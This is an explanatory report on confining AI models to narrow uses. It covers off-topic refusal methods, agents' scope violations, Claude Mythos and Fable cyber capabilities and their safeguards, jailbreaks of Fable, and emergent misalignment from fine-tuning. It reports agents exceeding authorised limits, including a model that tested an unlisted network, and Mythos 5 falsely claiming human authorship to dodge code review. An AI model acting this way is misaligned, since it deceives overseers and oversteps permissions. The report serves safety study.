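Lei and colleagues also tried adding two instructions to the end of the user's message, neither of which gave the model new information about its job. One was to focus on the system prompt again before answering, and the other was to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond.

The reminder about the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95. The model refused 85% of the reworded off-topic questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of relevant ones. Qwen-3 30B's score rose from 65 to 92. Both models could evidently detect off-topic questions, but the original instruction had too little influence by the time they answered.

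The reminder made some other assistants reject many more relevant questions. Google's Gemma-3 27B accepted 37% of them, down from 74%, and its score fell from 64 to 51. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused far more reworded questions, but its score fell from 80 to 71 because it also refused over 40% of relevant ones. In Chinese, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30%. GPT-5, which had less room to improve, gained about three points from either addition. A company therefore has to test such a reminder on the model and in the languages it uses.

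### Harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous ones

Off-topic answers can cause trouble even if they are harmless in themselves. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an assistant meant to answer questions about clinical research software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, a medically correct answer could still breach regulations or professional rules.

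Lei and colleagues argue that an agent which answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and they treat this as a proxy for the failure of its other safeguards. The proxy is indirect, because developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests whatever their system prompt. A chatbot that tells a bank's customer about Roman history may still refuse to help the same customer make a weapon. A model could also score well on OffTopicEval and give dangerous help to someone who disguised the request more skilfully. OffTopicEval contains only harmless questions, so it does not measure how often either happens.

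### Training a model to refuse other tasks

If an instruction is too weak, the developer can train the model to refuse. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways of doing this at IBM Research, using models with about 7 or 8 billion weights. They gave the models permitted tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, and examples of tasks to reject. They compared a system prompt alone with five other methods, all of which used the system prompt as well:

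- Fine-tuning trained the model to give correct answers to permitted requests and the reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest.
- Preference training, by a method called direct preference optimization, showed the model a correct answer and a refusal for each request and trained it to favour whichever was appropriate.
- A probe left the model alone. A small second network read the numbers inside the model as it processed a request and decided whether to accept it.
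- Circuit breakers disrupted the model's internal processing of off-topic requests.
- The last method applied fine-tuning first and circuit breakers afterwards.

Circuit breakers train a model to change how it represents off-topic requests. Let *r* be the list of numbers that represents a request inside the original model, and *r*′ the corresponding list after training. For permitted requests, training reduces ‖*r*′ − *r*‖², the squared distance between the two lists, so the model keeps working as before. For off-topic requests, it reduces max(0, cos(*r*, *r*′)), which reaches zero when the two lists, treated as arrows, are at right angles. The model then no longer represents the request in the way that let it answer. This method still trains the model to reject certain requests, which is a separate problem from trying to remove the underlying knowledge from the weights.

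Yunis and colleagues concluded that system prompting was "very insufficient". Plain fine-tuning did best when the examples of off-topic requests were varied. When they were not, the model learned to refuse the kinds of request it had seen and often answered others. One experiment shows how large this effect could be. The researchers permitted six kinds of language task and took all their off-topic training examples from mathematics and working out the results of programs. They then tested the model on further off-topic tasks of other kinds:

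| Method | Permitted tasks refused | Mathematics and program tasks refused | Other off-topic tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

On unfamiliar tasks, fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone. Circuit breakers and the probe did much better on these tasks, although the probe also rejected almost a fifth of permitted requests. A bank that fine-tuned its chatbot to refuse only programming and mathematics might therefore find that it passed the bank's own tests but still gave customers recipes.

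The variety of examples mattered more than their number, and most of the methods worked well with as few as 128. Circuit breakers were difficult to set up because small changes in the length of training or the choice of layers could greatly alter the results. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommended starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples were hard to get. They also found that fine-tuning and preference training mainly changed how the model represented the end of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed the representation throughout. They think this may be why circuit breakers better resisted prompts designed to get around them.

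These models are small and old by current standards, but more recent work found some of the same problems in models that process both images and text. *Steering to Say No* (2026) found that an instruction alone produced almost no refusals in some settings, and that fine-tuning on 200 examples was unreliable. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran worked better than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons.

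### Checks outside the prompt

A company can also put a check between the customer and the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that rejects or redirects off-topic requests and needs only on-topic examples to learn from. This avoids having to anticipate everything a customer might ask. Such a gate can still make both kinds of mistake, and the paper warns that it may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. (Developers use similar filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests.)

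According to The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, the shopping assistant on the clothing company Gap's website answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, which supplied the software, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* reports Sierra's claim that this person had tried to manipulate the assistants of more than a dozen clients. Sierra said its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one at Gap, where its guardrails were wrongly configured. If that account is right, the software around the model kept the other clients' assistants on topic, and without it the model would answer off-topic questions.

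Users can sometimes get an assistant off topic with little effort. When a reporter from The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people, the chatbot recommended two or three bottles. In CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), a round-up of similar cases, the analyst Ian Jacobs advises companies to enforce an assistant's scope in the product and "not just in the prompt".

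### Limits on what agents may do

By 2026 researchers were also testing instructions that limit where an agent may act. These matter more than limits on conversation because an agent can change things. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks, each with and without a stated limit on what they could do. Both versions of a task had the same goal and tested the same system. Without the limit, the models reached the goal in 12.2% to 81.1% of attempts, depending on the model.

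When the models were given a limit, they could reach the goal only by breaking that limit, and they still did so in 4.4% to 32.2% of attempts. In many other attempts, they broke the limit without reaching the goal. Counting both kinds of violation, the most compliant model stayed within its limits 86.7% of the time and the least compliant 34.4%. The instruction made violations less common but did not remove the models' ability to commit them.

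More capable models were sometimes more obedient. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal 10 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without limits, and stayed within the limits 35.6 points more often when they were imposed. Caldwell and colleagues point out that their tasks put agents under as much pressure as possible, because no permitted action could achieve the goal. Ordinary work often allows a permitted way to reach the goal, so violations should be rarer.

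Results for coding agents support this. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three agents each attempted 128 tasks. Under the original requests, Claude Code made unauthorised changes in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the requests stated what the agents were authorised to do, none of them made unauthorised changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, so these two could nearly always complete the task within their limits. Much of the earlier overreach apparently happened because the requests hadn't stated those limits.

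A model can exceed clear limits during a long task. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes people using language models to test the security of computer networks. One participant authorised a model to test two internal networks, but it also found and tested a third. In another session, the model suggested a target outside the authorised networks and the participant selected it. The model treated this as permission and continued even after identifying that the network was not on the original list. A firewall that allowed connections only to the listed networks would have stopped the model in both cases, regardless of how it interpreted its permissions.

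## Do dangerous capabilities remain in a model deployed for a narrow use?

Most methods that companies use to confine a general model to a narrow job leave its capabilities intact. A firewall, for example, can keep an agent out of a network, but the model behind the agent is still just as good at breaking in. Whether a dangerous capability remains depends on whether we are asking about the model, the product or the person using it.

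A model's *ceiling* is the most it can do under the best elicitation, which is the effort to bring out its full ability. Testers might give the model better tools, more time, repeated attempts or further training. A product's *exposure* is the part of that ability that the product makes available. A user's *reach* is what they can get out of the model, given their permissions, skill, money and patience.

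Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on a model that can break into computer networks. That ability is part of the model's ceiling, but the product exposes very little of it because the chatbot can only write messages and look up balances. A customer who gets the chatbot to ignore its instructions might get some written advice on hacking. A programmer at the bank who can call the model directly, with a different prompt and more tools, can use much more of the ability. Someone who stole the weights could use nearly all of it, given enough skill and computing power.

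Companies can control what users get from a model and what the model can act on, but these measures don't alter its weights, so its underlying capabilities remain. If a developer keeps the model on its own computers, users can only send it requests, and the developer can monitor them, tighten the rules quickly or close an account. Removing a tool, such as the ability to run programs, leaves the model able to describe an attack but not to carry it out. Permissions limit which files and networks the remaining tools can access. Developers can also vet customers and allow some of them more than others. For everyone else, they can block particular subjects with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers.

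### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but withheld it from the public, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models.

To hack a program, an attacker usually first finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe testing the model on both steps. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking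 it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program to check its guesses and wrote a report.

Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when users directed it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also reduced the skill required. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have a complete one by morning.

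Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't check this account against Anthropic's training data, but it is plausible, because a programmer repairing a flaw has to work out how the program can fail, which is also much of what an attacker needs to know. A company that wants a model only for fixing its own software would therefore also get much of the attacker's skill, just as the drug-discovery model's knowledge of toxicity could be used to find poisons.

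### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where gaining full control requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

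A 30% success rate is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

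In May AISI reported better results for a newer version of Claude Mythos. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated industrial control system, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The research organisation Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Glasswing partners had been using since April. AISI's first results therefore seem to have come from an earlier version and understated what those partners could do, so the better results may not reflect the quick improvement that Shah's title suggests.

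Test results can also understate what a model can do because the test doesn't draw out its full ability. AISI stopped its runs at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes another case. Its test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. With the standard test software, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, for 21 of the 41, and no other model achieved it for any. But one of those other models achieved it for two vulnerabilities when it ran in private software built around it.

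Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and reaches different conclusions about exploits and vulnerabilities. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was only 2 or 3 months ahead. The two models had similar scores on some tests because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview and both models were close to the maximum score on the older tests.

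The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 prominent organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities are not just hype, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

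### One model released as two

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights. Selected partners could use Mythos 5 for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was available to everyone but had additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The release is therefore close to an experiment in which the model's underlying capabilities stay fixed and only access to them varies.

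Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe checks each conversation, much like the one that Yunis and colleagues used to keep models on topic. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the two together determine whether it is blocked. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the weaker model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. Developers who call Fable directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

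Anthropic measured the underlying model's abilities by running Mythos 5 with its safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Share of ExploitBench goals reached | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Programs in which the model found a flaw that caused a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

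Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench and triggered consistently in all the other cybersecurity tests. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gave no separate scores for it. If so, the last column shows roughly what the public could get from Fable. It is not exact because, on ExploitBench, the stronger model worked for an average of 27 turns before the safeguards flagged an attempt.

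Passing these requests to Opus 4.8 cuts the success rate on Firefox exploits to a tenth, but Opus 4.8 reproduces known flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 does. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the Mythos models' clearest advantage is in writing exploits.

In a biology trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease with the model's help. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist in plant diseases. The sample was small and the task was beneficial, but similar skills could help someone develop a weapon, so Fable 5 hands over most advanced biology research to an Opus model as well.

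### What it takes to get past the safeguards

Fable's exposure is what an ordinary user can get from it. A determined attacker may get more, depending largely on how much effort they put in. Within a few hours, AISI's experts found a way to make Fable answer individual questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Fable was released.

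Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that it had trained not to refuse harmful requests. The attacker could divide a forbidden task into small pieces, and could go back or start again when it was blocked. It got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks, but got Fable 5, a newer and more capable model, to complete only 5%.

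In a public competition, people made roughly 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. They found two methods that each worked for a single task, and none that worked for most tasks. But the participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, and real attackers could do both. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them whenever somebody publishes a method that defeats them.

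Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and a second model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access to Fable on 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. In about three weeks, the public lost and regained access to most of Fable's abilities, though Anthropic changed only the software around the model.

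Anthropic argues that the original discovery was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this reasoning, getting past a safeguard should be judged by how much it adds to what a user could already do. This standard is sensible, although Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

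### What the safeguards cost

A strict classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable's classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only routine security work. The new classifier in July made this problem worse by flagging more ordinary programming.

This drawback became easier to see in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The two models have identical weights, and the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 also ran on the fallback model. A product that switches between models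 is therefore only as hard to misuse as the model it falls back on.

Anthropic later let Fable 5.1 do some of the vulnerability discovery that it had blocked in Fable 5. Weaker models were already fairly good at finding vulnerabilities, so blocking this had provided less protection than blocking exploits.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that the latest pair also share one underlying model. Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos for security or biomedical work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop alone can't confirm this because it could reflect either fewer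 false alarms or more missed attacks.

Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic now has the more capable Opus 5.5. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, close to Mythos 5.2's 89.6%. Using Opus 5.5 as the fallback could expose considerably more cybersecurity capability, unless its own safeguards prevented that.

Pogorelec also reports that business customers who have not gone through the vetting can use Mythos 5.2 in a product called Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. This is a narrow deployment of a model with a very high ceiling. Different people can now reach very different amounts of the same model's ability:

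| Person | What they can use | Cybersecurity help within their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8's answers to blocked requests |
| Business customer without vetting | Claude Security, running Mythos 5.2 | Finding and tracking vulnerabilities in code |
| Vetted organisation | Mythos 5.2 | Most of what the model can do |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | The model without its safeguards | Everything, given enough skill and computing power |

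### Agents that go wrong on ordinary tasks

Fable's classifiers mostly look for people who want something harmful. They are less useful against an agent that does something wrong while carrying out a harmless request. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tried to avoid a second review of its code by claiming that a human had written it.

In tests before release, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as violations while taking them. AISI's results, by contrast, show what a model can do when people direct it to attack a network and give it the access it needs. They are not evidence that it would attack one unprompted.

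An agent needs no rare skill to make a false claim about who wrote some code, so blocking advanced hacking would not prevent it. Permissions are a better remedy. If the review system identified the author from the account that submitted the code, regardless of what the agent wrote, the false claim would have no effect. Similarly, the bank's payment software could ask the customer to approve a transfer instead of relying on the chatbot's report.

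### When anyone can download the weights

Almost all of these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. If the bank builds its chatbot on a model with published weights, its system prompt restricts only its own customers, and anyone can download the model and use it for something else.

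The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Unlike a classifier, these refusals are built into the weights, but people who have the weights can train the model again. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such people could make it. The resulting paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the resources to build a similar model from scratch.

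They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities barely declined. They then trained one version, which had access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking challenges.

A model that refuses to answer questions may still be capable of answering them, as one of the biology tests shows. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them, but after the additional training it scored higher than human experts. Much of the knowledge must already have been in the released model, although Wallace and colleagues attribute the overall improvement in biology partly to new skill. The model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after being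 trained specifically for that task.

Overall, the modified models did worse on OpenAI's own tests than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release gpt-oss.

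The experiment is a much better guide to an open model's danger than a count of its refusals, because it measures something close to the most dangerous the model can be made. But its result depends on when it was run, since Wallace and colleagues based much of their case on how little gpt-oss added to what people could already get from other open models. Each new release could pass that test by being only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and open models could become far more dangerous over many releases.

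Open models have already become more capable. When Anthropic checked the Amazon researchers' findings in June 2026, Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. It is a successor to one of the open models in Wallace and colleagues' comparison. Epoch AI also cites the security company AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Neither result shows that an open model can write exploits as Mythos does, and the gap between models has been widest in exploit writing.

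In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. They did not say whether the weights would be public, which would affect how much control developers keep over the models. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model within days and train a better classifier. If people had already downloaded the weights, Anthropic could not have withdrawn those copies or added the new classifier to them.

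## Does training a model for one task change only that task?

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become, but most companies fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons. A bank might train its chatbot on records of past enquiries so that it answers in the bank's style. The chatbot's behaviour may also change on subjects that none of the training examples mentioned, and it may keep abilities it appears to have lost, although the bank would probably expect the training to change only how it answers banking questions.

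### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied very small networks whose original abilities they knew exactly. One network could count how often a particular letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Suppose the network can already count a's and is being trained to count b's, but every training string has exactly three more b's than a's. It can get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding three. A network that does this will answer five instead of nine when given a string with two a's and nine b's.

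When a network already had an ability that helped with the new task, fine-tuning usually kept that ability and added a step that Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". The researchers could often remove the wrapper by deleting a few weights or neurons, and the network then did its old task again. Even when a network seemed to have lost an ability, a little more training on the old data quickly revived it. A small language model trained on simple stories behaved the same way.

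Experiments on commercial models are less precise but support the same conclusion. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20. When they tested it on 330 other harmful requests, the share of answers that got the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about all 11 kinds of prohibited use that these requests covered, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must already have had most of the knowledge. Its safety training had mainly taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning can also add real skill, as the biology training of gpt-oss apparently did, but a company that trains a model for one job should not assume that the model can no longer do others.

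### Broad changes from narrow data

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a programming task and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or told users to electrocute themselves, even though the examples had nothing to do with violence or politics. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment.

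*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but users explicitly requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. The insecure code therefore could not explain the effect by itself, and Betley and colleagues suggested that it mattered whether the assistant's behaviour implied bad intentions.

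Another language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the team fixed in advance, as Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The lower figure is fairer because the team picked the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers. Many of the questions also invite bad behaviour, such as by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, so even 6% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use.

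### How much the effect varies

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two results as misalignment. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only the two largest instruction-trained ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of two training runs, while three others did in one run.

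When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned. They also cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42% of the time after training on medical data. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since a model trained to disregard patients' safety will do badly on general questions about harm.

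The most recent comparison tries to exclude that kind of overlap. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and discarded test questions from the same field as the training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. If *r* is the share of answers that show a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share afterwards, the shift is

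Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that deceived in 60% of its answers before training and 77% afterwards would have a shift of 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A shift of zero means no change, and a shift of one means that every answer now shows the behaviour.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
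| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

When the researchers trained the models on good answers to the same prompts, the average shift was close to zero, so the bad answers caused most of the change. The amount of change depended heavily on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger effects in larger models. This comparison shows no clear relation to model size, but it included no model above 70 billion weights.

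The two newest models changed least, which might mean that developers have learned to make models more resistant. But the training may simply have had less influence on one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, because in 48 of its 64 layers low-rank fine-tuning did not alter the parts that combine information across the text. Ministral, which changed most, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes.

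An overall score can also hide a large change. Gemma-4-31B had a low average but became much more deceptive. Training on insecure code, the original dataset, produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet it increased discrimination by 0.18. A company that asked only those questions would have concluded that the training did no harm.

### Characters learned in pretraining

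In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. Each feature is a direction in which the activity can move, and many correspond to a recognisable theme.

The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked about 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become. They then added each of the top thousand to the original model's activity, a technique called steering. Ten features had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions made them behave better. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally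 questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

This suggests how the change could spread. To predict text well, a model has to represent many kinds of speaker, including villains and satirists. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, and strengthening the model's representation of villains does so for every example at once. But the model also associates villains with violence, crime and a desire for power, so its answers on those subjects change too. The educational control fits this explanation, because a teacher who provides flawed code on request is not a villain.

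Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, which gave it a score for each answer but no bad answers to copy. It still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version did, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusal training.

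Nadaf tested a similar idea in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning it. He told the model that a speaker was either reckless or cautious, had it read the same answers in both cases, and recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. These directions were similar for four unrelated subjects. When he blocked them throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

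However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour. In this model, the bad advice and the broader misalignment seem to have depended on the same internal structure. Nadaf's evidence comes from a single model, and his results for code do not match the original controls. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. In a model of this size, the stated purpose of the code did not prevent the misalignment.

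### Why the change is hard to confine

The persona explanation still leaves a puzzle. A model trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money and behave normally otherwise. That would fit the training examples just as well as giving bad advice about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that the general solution is much easier for a model to reach, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

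They compared the two solutions by efficiency and stability. A change to the weights is efficient if it improves performance on the training data a lot for its size, and stable if small disturbances barely reduce that performance. To give bad advice only about finance, the model also has to check whether a question is about finance. If every training example is about finance, this check never improves the model's score, so training doesn't favor it. A general tendency to give bad advice scores just as well and requires a simpler change.

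Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They tried 29 schedules for training one model on risky financial advice. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well while staying better aligned on other subjects.

Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with insecure code, because their models usually learned to write it before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that led to misalignment, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. They could not stop GPT-4o partway, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

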